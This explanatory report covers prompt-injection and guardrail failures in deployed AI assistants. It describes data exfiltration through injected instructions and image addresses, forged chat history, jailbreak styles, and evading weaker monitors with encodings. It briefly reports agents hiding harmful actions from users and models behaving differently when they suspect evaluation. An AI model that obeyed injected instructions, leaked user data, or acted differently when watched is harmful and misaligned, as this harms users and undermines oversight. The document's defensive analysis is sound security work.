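ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agents for working with customer records. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, reports that only organisations with Web-to-Lead enabled were vulnerable. Web-to-Lead puts a form on a public website and saves each submission as a possible customer, so a stranger could place instructions among the company's records without an account.

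The instructions took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce to process the new entry, according to SQ Magazine. The agent then looked up other customer records and put the data in an image address. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* lists contact details, sales plans and internal communications among the data at risk. Salesforce's security policy still allowed an expired domain that anyone could buy for $5.

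Researchers at the security firm Noma confirmed the attack by sending data to their own server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce has re-secured the domain and now blocks its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

The best-documented case from 2026 again involved Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-42824, in the search page of Copilot's business edition. The attacker had to persuade an employee to click a link to a genuine Microsoft page. Part of the link's address was meant to contain a search query, but Copilot also followed instructions placed there. The attack was harder to block than a malicious document because the instructions arrived as if the employee had typed them, and the link led to a domain that security software trusts.

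Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and put the result in an image address. Microsoft's protection turned any page code in the reply into harmless text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address, including the attacker's.

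Varonis' example attack extracts the subject line of one email. That could be enough to break into another account, since companies often put login codes in subject lines. Varonis also lists meeting details and company files among the data at risk. The published attack doesn't extract these, but the risk is a reasonable inference from what Copilot could search.

ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* states that Microsoft has fixed the flaw on its servers and that there are no reports of active exploitation. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to act, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 after judging that no action was needed. Microsoft is right that the victim had to act,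 because Varonis' attack begins with a click.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak, about a year apart, sent data out in almost the same way. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EchoLeak, but its policy still trusted another service that would contact any address it received, and SearchLeak used that service. Varonis advises security teams to look for such services among their approved domains. ForcedLeak is a reason for them to also check that their company still owns every domain it trusts.

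### From a chat reply to an administrator's account

During a red team exercise, the security company Quarkslab used an ordinary account on a client's production LLM application to gain access to an administrator's account. For confidentiality, Quarkslab published a reconstruction of the attack using a fictional medical assistant called FailMed AI. It used a custom model because the original was no longer available. Readers can see how the flaws combined, but they can't check the details of the client's system.

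The application didn't effectively limit the number of messages, so the testers used an automated tool to send a large set of prepared attacks. They noticed that the page loaded images contained in the model's replies. An attacker who persuaded a patient to paste in a prepared message could have used this to obtain a summary of that patient's medical data.

The testers then got the model to include a script in its reply. The browser ran it because the page had not made the model's output safe to display and the site lacked a proper content security policy, which could have stopped the script. At this point the testers could attack only themselves, because the script ran in their own conversation.

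The script could read the token in the site's login cookie and send it to another server, because the developers hadn't used HttpOnly, a setting that hides cookies from scripts. Anyone holding the token could use the account without a password.

The testers still needed to run the script in someone else's browser. The application had no share button, but each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server returned conversations without checking who owned them. The testers could therefore send a victim a link to the testers' conversation. If a signed-in user opened it, the script would run and send that user's token to the testers. If that user was an administrator, the testers would gain full control of the platform.

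Each flaw was fairly modest alone. The last column below is based on how these protections normally work in browsers.

| Flaw | What it allowed alone | Effect of repairing only this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The page displayed model output unsafely | Images and scripts in the user's own chat | The script would not have run |
| No proper content security policy | Nothing until a script reached the page | A strict policy would have blocked the script |
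| Scripts could read the login cookie | Nothing until a script reached the page | The script couldn't have copied the token, but it could still have acted as the administrator while the page was open |
| No ownership check on conversations | Reading other users' chats | Ordinary users would have been safe, but an administrator might be allowed to open any conversation |

Hiding the cookie or checking ownership would still have left some risk to an administrator. This supports Quarkslab's main recommendation to treat the model's output as untrusted and encode it before display, so that the browser shows the script as text instead of running it. Quarkslab also recommends a strict content security policy and proper ownership checks.

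A better-trained model might have refused to write the script, but the testers were working in their own chat and could have kept rewording the request.

Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, had a similar flaw in 2025. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* explains that researchers used prompt injection to make the chatbot produce malicious code, which could steal session cookies and might have given attackers access to company systems. An attack on Lenovo's staff would have needed an employee to view the chatbot's reply, because the code can steal cookies only from a browser that displays the reply. Lenovo has since patched the flaw.

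The same OECD page contains machine-written summaries of the press coverage, and they differ on whether anyone exploited the chatbot. One describes "actual exploitation and realized harm", while another notes that its source article does not specify an actual breach. Several summaries seem to describe a working demonstration as harm that has already happened. They don't identify an attacker or a victim, so they are poor evidence of a real attack.

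| Case | Precondition | Data at risk | What the user had to do | Repair | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Copilot could retrieve outside emails | Emails and files | Ask Copilot a related question | Fixed on Microsoft's servers | None, according to Microsoft |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Web-to-Lead enabled | Customer and sales records | Ask the agent to process a new entry | Domain secured and untrusted addresses blocked | Not established beyond the researchers' test |
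| Lenovo's Lena, 2025 | The page ran code in the chatbot's replies | Session cookies, possibly company systems | View the reply | Patched | Conflicting summaries, no identified victim |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Access to Copilot's business search | Emails, meeting details and files | Click a link | Fixed on Microsoft's servers | None reported |

No victims are known, which is somewhat reassuring, especially for EchoLeak, where Microsoft could examine its own servers. But these attacks are hard for a victim to notice. In SearchLeak, the browser contacted only Microsoft's domains, so a company watching its employees' web traffic would have seen nothing obviously wrong.

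### How often injections succeed

Most published success rates measure whether a model follows an injected instruction, which is only one stage of an exfiltration attack. A product may still block the image or tool call that would send the data out. However, the rates are useful for judging how much a product can rely on its model to resist such instructions.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the large public competition held in March and April 2025, which also compared direct and indirect attacks. The agents worked with simulated tools and had written policies to follow. Participants got immediate feedback and could use it to refine their attacks.

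| Attacker's goal | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Producing forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These figures are shares of user sessions. One session could include several messages, which probably explains why the paper's average is so much higher than its success rate per attempt. The models are now old, but the gap between the columns is still informative. Indirect attacks obtained confidential data almost four times as often as direct ones, so an audit that tested only what users type would have missed the more effective route.

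The organisers also collected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attempt at each forbidden behaviour produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models. Every attack in the collection had already worked at least once, so these figures apply to an attacker with a good library of attacks rather than a beginner.

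Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition on indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared directly with the 27.1% from 2025, because that figure is per session and the competitions used different scenarios and rules.

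In most scenarios, the later competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly double its official success rate. The published figures imply a rate of about 2% for Claude Opus 4.5, four times its official rate. These higher rates are more relevant to exfiltration, because the data has been stolen whether or not the agent mentions it.

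A rate of 0.5% may also mislead an owner about how an attack would proceed. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. The low rate therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to find a working attack. An attacker can make the failed attempts on their own account, where the victim won't see them, and send only the version that works.

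An attacker may not need to know exactly which model the victim uses. In the organisers' collection, 44 attacks had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing an injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. An attacker emailing Leila would have to guess what she will ask and which tools her assistant has. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that even a low success rate can be a real risk for an agent that processes thousands of outside messages a day.

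A model's results can vary widely between tests. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of 1.3% in that competition. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, attackers compromised it in 8.4% of runs. The average across the benchmark's models was 19.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview reached 41.9%. An owner comparing two models should therefore use results from the same test.

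*INFUSE* also measured whether the models still completed the user's task. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75.0% of tasks without an attack and 52.6% with one. This drop of 22.4 percentage points is much larger than the 8.4% of runs that attackers compromised, so some injections probably disrupted the task without taking control of the model, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

Success also depends on the attacker's goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that write compliance documents. Attempts to exfiltrate data succeeded 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and 40% on GPT-4o, a much older model. Attempts to falsify the document's content succeeded every time on GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 5's average across all attacks was 10.7%, so an owner who looked only at the average would overestimate the risk of exfiltration and underestimate the risk of at least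 one other type of attack. The test documents were synthetic, and real ones may be harder or easier to attack.

Developers' own reports are often the only source for their newest models. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, attacks succeeded in about 0.5% of attempts, with 200 attempts per scenario and extra safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the newer model did about as well or better on every prompt injection test included. The agent tests also left out Anthropic's additional production safeguards, so a finished product may be harder to attack. But Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

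Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It could also make injection tests less reliable, if a model resists an injected instruction in an obvious test but follows a similar one in an ordinary email.

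The safeguards around a model matter even more when its weights are public. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists several tests that outsiders ran on the open-weight model Beam before its release, including a public bounty for indirect prompt injections. Those tests can help Reflection AI improve the model, but a company that runs Beam on its own servers still has to build its own filters, restrict the model's tools and check which addresses its pages can contact.

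## Restrictions that fail in the application around the model

Model providers train their models to refuse some requests from anyone, such as requests for help making a weapon. That training doesn't cover the furniture shop's own rules, such as discussing only furniture, charging the catalogue price and refunding no more than £100, so the shop has to enforce them itself. It can do so in four places.

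| Where the rule is | Example | How a customer could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The chat box stops accepting text after 500 characters | Send the request without using the page |
| System prompt | An instruction to discuss only furniture | Persuade the model to answer anyway |
| Server-side filter | A classifier rejects messages on other topics | Find wording it misclassifies, or a kind of input it doesn't receive |
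| Business code | The refund function rejects amounts over £100 | Find an error in the code or in the data it uses |

A limit in the browser can warn a customer that a message is too long before it is sent, but it can't stop anyone who wants to bypass it. The best choice among the other three places to enforce a rule depends on whether ordinary code can test the rule exactly. Code can check a refund limit by comparing two numbers, a price by looking it up in the catalogue, and an age limit by comparing two dates, provided that the shop has a reliable date of birth. A topic restriction has no exact test, so a model or classifier has to judge the text. For example, a customer who asks how to get red wine out of a sofa is probably asking about furniture, but one who asks how to get it out of a shirt probably isn't.

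Many rules combine an exact test with a judgement. For example, a shop might refund up to £100 for goods that arrived damaged in the last 30 days. Code can check the amount and the delivery date, so the model only has to assess the damage. This limits the loss from a customer who deceives the model to £100 per order, but only if the code counts earlier refunds on that order. If it checks each request alone, a customer can recover the full £180 price of a table by asking for £90 twice.

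An assistant can quote a price that the checkout won't apply. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes adding a comment about a non-existent promotional code to a company's forum. Once the company's crawler had indexed the page, the assistant could cite the code to customers as official information. A checkout that looks up every code will reject the fake one, so the company loses no money on the sale, but it has to deal with customers who believed its assistant.

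### Checks that cover only part of the input

A filter can only block content that it receives. Suppose the shop's topic filter examines each new message separately. A customer mentions football while describing where his new armchair will go, then asks in his next message for a poem about "that". Neither message looks off topic by itself, but the model receives both and writes a poem about football.

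Filters on an agent's input and output can also miss what happens between them. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the security company Zenity built a replica of a McKinsey customer-service agent and connected it to a test database of customer records. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s researchers say* reports that the researcher Sharbat emailed instructions to the agent and received the records in reply. He said such agents often have an input filter and an output filter, but nothing between the model and its tools.

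A company may also check one route to the model and forget another. The furniture shop might filter messages from its website but not from its mobile app, or check typed text but not the words in an uploaded picture, which Kroll's testers used against the refund agent. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a similar gap between chat and telephone support. A chat agent may count wrong guesses at a verification code, while the phone system lets a caller hang up and start again. They say they once took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number, which have only 10,000 possible values.

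### Conversation history from the browser

A model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies, so the application has to send it the earlier messages every time. The server can store these messages, or the browser can send the whole conversation with each new message. The second design is simple and means the company holds fewer private chats, but the user can change anything the browser sends.

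That includes the assistant's half of the conversation. Maria could insert a reply in which the assistant appears to have approved a £500 refund, then ask it to go ahead. The model has no separate record to check this against, and models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have written. The refund function's £100 limit would still stop her, but a limit set only in the system prompt might not.

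An attacker can also forge history by email. In one example from Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, the attacker writes an email that appears to quote an earlier approval from the company. The support system displays the quotation as a genuine staff message, and the agent treats a $4,200 refund as approved.

The fault is common in ready-made chatbots that companies add to their websites. Researchers at the ACTION AI Institute studied 20 such plugins. Eight, used by more than 1,500 websites, did not verify the chat history. Three, used by more than 500 websites, included the system prompt in the browser's request, so visitors could read it. If the server used that copy, visitors could presumably also rewrite the rules before the model received them.

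These counts show how widespread the fault is, but not how much harm it does. If a chatbot only answers questions, a visitor who forges the conversation history may mislead nobody else. Security professionals disagreed about this after testers found the fault in a chatbot run by Eurostar, the train operator.

### The Eurostar chatbot

Ross Donald, who leads a penetration testing team at the British security firm Pen Test Partners, came across Eurostar's chatbot while planning a train journey from London. Eurostar had not commissioned a test, but it had published a policy inviting outsiders to report flaws. According to Cybersecitalia's *Quando si sfrutta un chatbot aziendale per sferrare attacchi cyber*, Donald first noticed that the chatbot refused even to say how it was and gave every forbidden question exactly the same refusal. A model would probably have varied its wording, so the repetition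 suggested that a separate filter produced the reply.

*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes Donald's findings at length. The browser sent the whole conversation to the server with each new message. Messages that had passed the filter could carry a signature, a server-issued code that stops matching if someone edits the text. The design was sensible, but the server checked only the signature on the latest message. Donald could therefore send a harmless message, get a valid signature for it, and rewrite the earlier messages in his browser. Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) adds that the latest message could be empty.

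Checking every signature would have revealed the edits. The user might still have deleted or rearranged genuine messages without detection, unless each signature also covered the message's position in the conversation.

Pen Test Partners reported four flaws:

1. **Guardrail bypass.** Edited earlier messages reached the model without passing the filter.
2. **Information disclosure.** Through those messages, Donald used prompt injection to obtain the system prompt and the name of the underlying model.
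3. **HTML injection.** The system prompt told the model to write its replies in HTML, the code of web pages, so that it could link to help articles. The chat window displayed this code unsanitised, and Donald got the model to return code of his choosing, including scripts.
4. **Unverified identifiers.** Each conversation and message had a long identifier, but the server also accepted made-up values such as "hello".

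Donald reported the flaws by email on 11 June 2025 and wrote again on 18 June, but received no reply. On 7 July his colleague Ken Munro contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, which summarises The Register's reporting, says that Eurostar told Munro about a week later to use the reporting programme the testers had already used. On 31 July the testers learned that Eurostar had no record of their report. Eurostar had moved to a new reporting system in the meantime and later found the original email.

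According to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*, Munro asked during the LinkedIn exchange for confirmation that Eurostar had received the reports, and the head of security replied that some people would see this as blackmail. Several headlines presented this as a direct accusation by the company, which overstates one executive's hedged remark in a private message. It was still a poor response to a request for acknowledgement, and none of the accounts describes a threat or a demand for money.

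Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December 2025. Eurostar told City AM (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that the chatbot was an experimental service with no access to other systems, and that no sensitive customer data was at risk because it was all behind a customer login. The testers also found no customer data, but they say they did not try to reach other people's conversations or details.

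Eurostar said it had addressed the issues promptly, but it couldn't find Donald's report 50 days after he sent it. Those facts are hard to reconcile unless its developers had found the flaws themselves. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) says it is unclear exactly what Eurostar fixed, and Donald wrote that he didn't know whether every issue had been fully fixed. He may have seen that his attacks no longer worked without learning what had changed.

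### Did the testers find a vulnerability?

Michael D'Angelo published a rebuttal arguing that most of this was not a vulnerability. He defines a vulnerability as a case where someone crossed a security boundary, such as the one between two users, and caused demonstrable harm. He discloses at the start that he works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for red teaming LLMs. He knows the subject and has no obvious reason to play down LLM flaws in general, though he may have a reason to criticise a rival way of finding them. Pen Test Partners sells security tests and benefits from the publicity its findings attract.

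| Reported flaw | What the testers demonstrated | What they did not demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail bypass | Unchecked text reached the model | Access to data or actions that the filter protected |
| Information disclosure | The model revealed its instructions | A secret in them, or a further attack that used them |
| HTML injection | Code of their choosing appeared in their own chat | The same code in another person's browser |
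| Unverified identifiers | The server accepted invalid values | Access to another person's conversation |

D'Angelo argues that a user who gets past the filter of a public help chatbot with no tools has only steered a model with different text, which anyone can do with any LLM. This is a good argument against a high severity rating, because the bypass gave no access to data or money. But it was still a guardrail bypass, because Eurostar had built a filter and a signature scheme to restrict what people could ask, and both failed. In practice, people could have used the model for their own purposes at Eurostar's expense, as a commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out.

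D'Angelo's case is strongest on the system prompt. He notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude's consumer apps and that xAI publishes Grok's. The testers did not report finding a password in Eurostar's prompt, or any important rule that existed only there. The model's name is even less informative. Another forum commenter observed that models often misidentify themselves, so the name could have been a guess unless the testers confirmed it by other means.

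Both sides agree that Eurostar needed to fix the HTML injection. Donald could attack only himself, which testers call self-XSS and bug bounty programmes often refuse to pay for. D'Angelo accepts that the flaw would become serious if support staff read the transcripts or if users could share their conversations. Neither condition is unusual. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) describes a ChatGPT flaw that exposed private chats through a shared conversation, and Quarkslab's testers started with a script in their own chat and reached an administrator's account. The Eurostar testers showed the beginning of such an attack, but not that the rest was possible on Eurostar's site.

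The unverified identifiers are the hardest to judge because nobody finished testing them. Donald's evidence doesn't fully support his claim of "a clear path" to an attack in which one user's code would appear in another user's chat. A server that accepts "hello" as an identifier may just start a new conversation under that name, and a victim would see the attacker's messages only if their own browser loaded the same conversation. D'Angelo's evidence is also incomplete because, as he points out, testing access to other users would have been out of scope. If Eurostar's rules allowed it, the testers could perhaps have settled the question without accessing a stranger's data by opening two sessions of their own and trying to read one from the other.

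The testers' main argument, as Donald wrote, was that the greater risk would come once Eurostar let the chatbot handle personal data or account details. Companies do connect chatbots to such data, sometimes carelessly. A Hacker News commenter describes reviewing an employer's planned chatbot and finding within three minutes that it could look up any customer's orders. Zenity's replica agent also showed that an agent connected to customer records can quickly disclose them.

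Access to bookings would make some of the four flaws more dangerous than others. If the booking system checked the signed-in customer before every action, an attacker who forged the chat history still could not open anyone else's booking. The forgery would matter if Eurostar relied on the conversation as proof that a customer had verified her identity or that staff had approved a refund. A script in a reply would become more dangerous as soon as customers used the chat while signed in.

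D'Angelo is therefore mostly right about how severe the issues were in June 2025, and Donald conceded in the post that they "weren't desperately serious". The testers were right that Eurostar should fix them before giving the chatbot more to do, since developers who add a booking tool may assume that the existing checks work. An audit report can reflect both views by rating the flaw as it is now and naming the change that would raise the rating, such as giving the chatbot access to bookings.

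No customer is known to have lost anything because of these flaws. The main harm to Eurostar was probably bad publicity, much of it about how the company had treated the people who reported the flaws.

### Assistants that work outside their purpose

The dispute over Eurostar was mostly about access to data. Other restrictions limit which topics an assistant discusses or which tasks it does, and breaking them can matter even if the model has no access to anything.

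One of Cobalt's anonymised cases involves an AI tutor that an educational software company built to give students helpful, age-appropriate answers. Cobalt's testers, working manually, got past its content filters and instructions by choosing their wording carefully. They obtained replies unsuitable for the students, including discussions of human reproduction.

Whether such a reply breaks the rules depends on the student's age. Human reproduction is ordinary biology for a 15-year-old but may be unsuitable for a seven-year-old. Cobalt's account doesn't give the students' ages or quote the replies, so readers can't judge how bad they were. Cobalt recommended stricter input validation, stronger output filtering and a revised system prompt, all of which still depend on judging text. If the school's records contain each student's year group, ordinary code could at least use it to choose which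 standard the output filter applies, so a student couldn't get older students' material by claiming to be 16.

Cobalt found the problem in a test and reports no cases of students seeing such a reply, so the known cost to the owner was the test and the repair. If a child or parent had found it first, the company could have lost its users' trust. Cobalt names that loss and damage to the company's reputation as the main dangers.

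A second Cobalt case shows why some scope rules should be enforced through permissions. A financial technology company built a tool to analyse certain datasets. The tool refused a tester's direct requests for restricted data, but the tester led it through intermediate steps until it retrieved information outside its intended scope. Only the model's refusal had kept the user from the data. The company could remove the tool's access to the restricted data, whereas the tutor's owner can't remove biology from what the model knows. Cobalt recommended more detailed permissions. The harm was again only potential, but it would have fallen on the people whose financial data the tool could reach.

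The restaurant chain Chipotle has a chatbot, Pepper, that takes food orders and runs on Amelia, a conversation system made by IPsoft. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens* reports that in March 2026 developers found that Pepper would also answer complex programming questions and write Python code. One of them, Maksim Soltan, then worked out how the chat page communicated with its server, so that other programs could use Pepper as a free language model.

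Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quotes the description of a project that took this further. Its makers copied OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, made Pepper its default model and added Chipotle's colours. They were also looking at the chatbots of Home Depot, Sephora, Nordstrom and IKEA. Any limit Chipotle had placed in the chat page would not have stopped this, because the coding assistant didn't use the page.

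According to *This AI Coding Tool Runs on Burritos*, Chipotle's representatives first dismissed the reports as misinformation, and the company later quietly patched the chatbot. These claims need better confirmation, but if the chatbot did need a patch, Chipotle's denial was wrong.

None of these accounts reports a leak of customers' data or says how much the free use cost Chipotle. To see how the cost could grow, suppose the furniture shop pays £2 per million tokens, so that a refund conversation of 3,000 tokens costs it 0.6p. A coding assistant may send 100,000 tokens of a user's program with each request, and 200 such requests in a day would cost the shop £40, about the same as 6,700 refund conversations. The shop could limit this loss by having its server count and cap the tokens each visitor uses, which doesn't require deciding whether a request is about furniture.

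## Failures of model refusals and content filters

A token cap limits the bill for free use but doesn't stop a customer from generating a single phishing email. To enforce rules about content, developers rely on the model's trained refusals and on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. Both depend on training examples, so both make mistakes on text that differs from those examples.

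### Four chances to stop a request

Suppose Victor uses the furniture shop's assistant to impersonate a bank in emails. Four layers of safeguards might stop him.

| Layer | What it receives | What it decides | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The whole context window | Whether the reply is an answer or a refusal | Requests unlike those in its training |
| Input classifier | Usually the latest message | Whether the message reaches the model | A purpose spread over several messages |
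| Output classifier | The reply, usually with the request | Whether the user sees the reply | Text that is harmful only because of its later use |
| Account monitoring | Many conversations from one account | Whether to warn, limit or suspend the user | Early attempts, and attackers with several accounts |

In refusal training, the developer takes a model that has already learned to continue text and trains it further on requests paired with good and bad replies. For harmful requests the good reply is a refusal, so the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. The model doesn't check requests against a list of banned topics, and its training has also made helpful answers more likely. If Victor's wording resembles ordinary office work more than it resembles the harmful examples, the model may help him.

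An input classifier would probably flag a plain request for a fake bank email, but an attacker could spread the request over several messages that each look harmless. The output classifier may miss the finished email because it can be almost identical to a genuine notice. Account monitoring is more likely to catch the attacker, because it can detect that one customer has requested forty such emails for nine banks in a week, but by then the attacker already has the emails.

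Waiting for the complete reply before running an output classifier delays the response for every customer. If the page instead shows words as the model writes them, an attacker may read the useful part before the classifier has enough text to judge.

Business Standard's *Explained* describes several broad classes of bypass. An attacker may present a request as role-play or professional research, disguise it with codes, odd spellings or translation, approach it gradually over several exchanges, or fill the context window with invented examples of an assistant complying. Disguises exploit a difference in ability between the model and its classifier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that an attacker can converse with a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. Upgrading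 the model while keeping the old filter can therefore make the feature easier to attack.

### The price of a false alarm

A classifier typically scores each message, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it is flagged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent customers.

Suppose a filter detects 95% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If a feature receives one million messages, 1,000 of them malicious, the filter catches 950 attacks, misses 50 and raises 9,990 false alarms. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct, even though it classifies about 99% of all messages correctly.

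If π is the share of messages that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = π*d* / ( π*d* + (1 − π)*f* )

When attacks are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Detecting every attack would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

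The operator usually can't improve one rate without worsening the other. The strict and lenient rows below illustrate this tradeoff with invented rates.

| Threshold | Detected | False alarms | Attacks missed | Legitimate messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |

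Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one stops 40 more attacks but flags 39,960 more legitimate messages, about a thousand for each attack. If the filter blocks the messages it flags, the provider of a model that could help someone build a weapon might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but a furniture shop should not.

A flagged message can also go to a slower, more expensive check. Suppose this check, like the filter, catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. It would confirm about 903 of the attacks and 100 of the false alarms, so about 90% of the remaining flags would be correct, but it would miss another 47 or 48 attacks. If the check makes exactly the same mistakes as the filter, it will confirm all 10,940 flags and remove no false alarms.

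Account monitoring also depends on the assumption that errors are unrelated. If they are, and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a legitimate customer who sends 20 messages has an 18% chance of at least one flag but less than two chances in a million of five or more. A rule that suspends accounts after five flags would then rarely suspend a legitimate customer. But real errors tend to repeat. A nurse who often asks about lethal doses may be flagged every time for the same innocent reason.

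Published error rates are much worse than 95% and 1%. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guardrail models (language models that act as classifiers) on 13 public datasets of attacks and ordinary text. The last two columns apply the models' rates to the same million messages.

| Guardrail model | Detected | False alarms | Legitimate messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
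|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 41% | 10% | 99,900 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54% | 7% | 69,930 | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 51% | 6% | 59,940 | 0.8% |

A real shop would probably do better than this, because messages about sofas are easier to classify than the text in research datasets. Some of the datasets also contain injections hidden in documents, which a filter built for harmful requests may not be designed to catch.

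Checking a sample of real verdicts would show the owner of a content filter how often it is wrong, but Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft explain that privacy rules and contracts often forbid staff to read customers' messages. They tried having a separate model predict whether each verdict was right. Given ten labelled examples, GPT-5.4 judged the verdicts of the guardrail Granite Guardian correctly 84% of the time, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. The gains were smaller for the two better guardrails. Other versions of the method produced confidence scores that were far from the true accuracy, so the method is more useful for choosing which verdicts to check again than for estimating how often a filter is wrong.

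### Familiar attacks and new ones

Detection rates also depend heavily on a filter's previous exposure to similar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models in November 2025, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as research or company business. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

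Young reports that accuracy fell on the new prompts for every model. However, 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that approved every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, an apparent drop of 31 or 32 points.

The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published totals to separate out the harmful prompts. They are ranges because the paper doesn't give each model's results on the ten harmless new prompts. Young's comparison leaves out the tenth model, a community version of LlamaGuard.

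| Model | Reported drop in accuracy (points) | Harmful public prompts detected | Harmful new prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
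| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The large drop for Qwen3Guard is real, and the three models that did best on public attacks lost the most on new ones. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported drop of 26 points seems to come almost entirely from the harmless prompts. It was about equally bad at detecting public and new attacks.

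Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in some models' training data, but accepts that the test can't prove it. The new prompts may also just be harder or more debatable. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, meaning attempts to trick staff. An employee could ask that innocently, and a filter that blocked it would annoy many honest users. Young also designed the new prompts around attack styles expected to succeed, and there are so few of them that the margin of error is about 8 points.

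An independent test supports the general conclusion. Qwen3Guard 8B detected 82% of all harmful prompts in Young's test and 54% of those in Faulkner and colleagues' datasets. A filter's detection rate on an owner's own traffic could therefore be very different from the rate in its product description.

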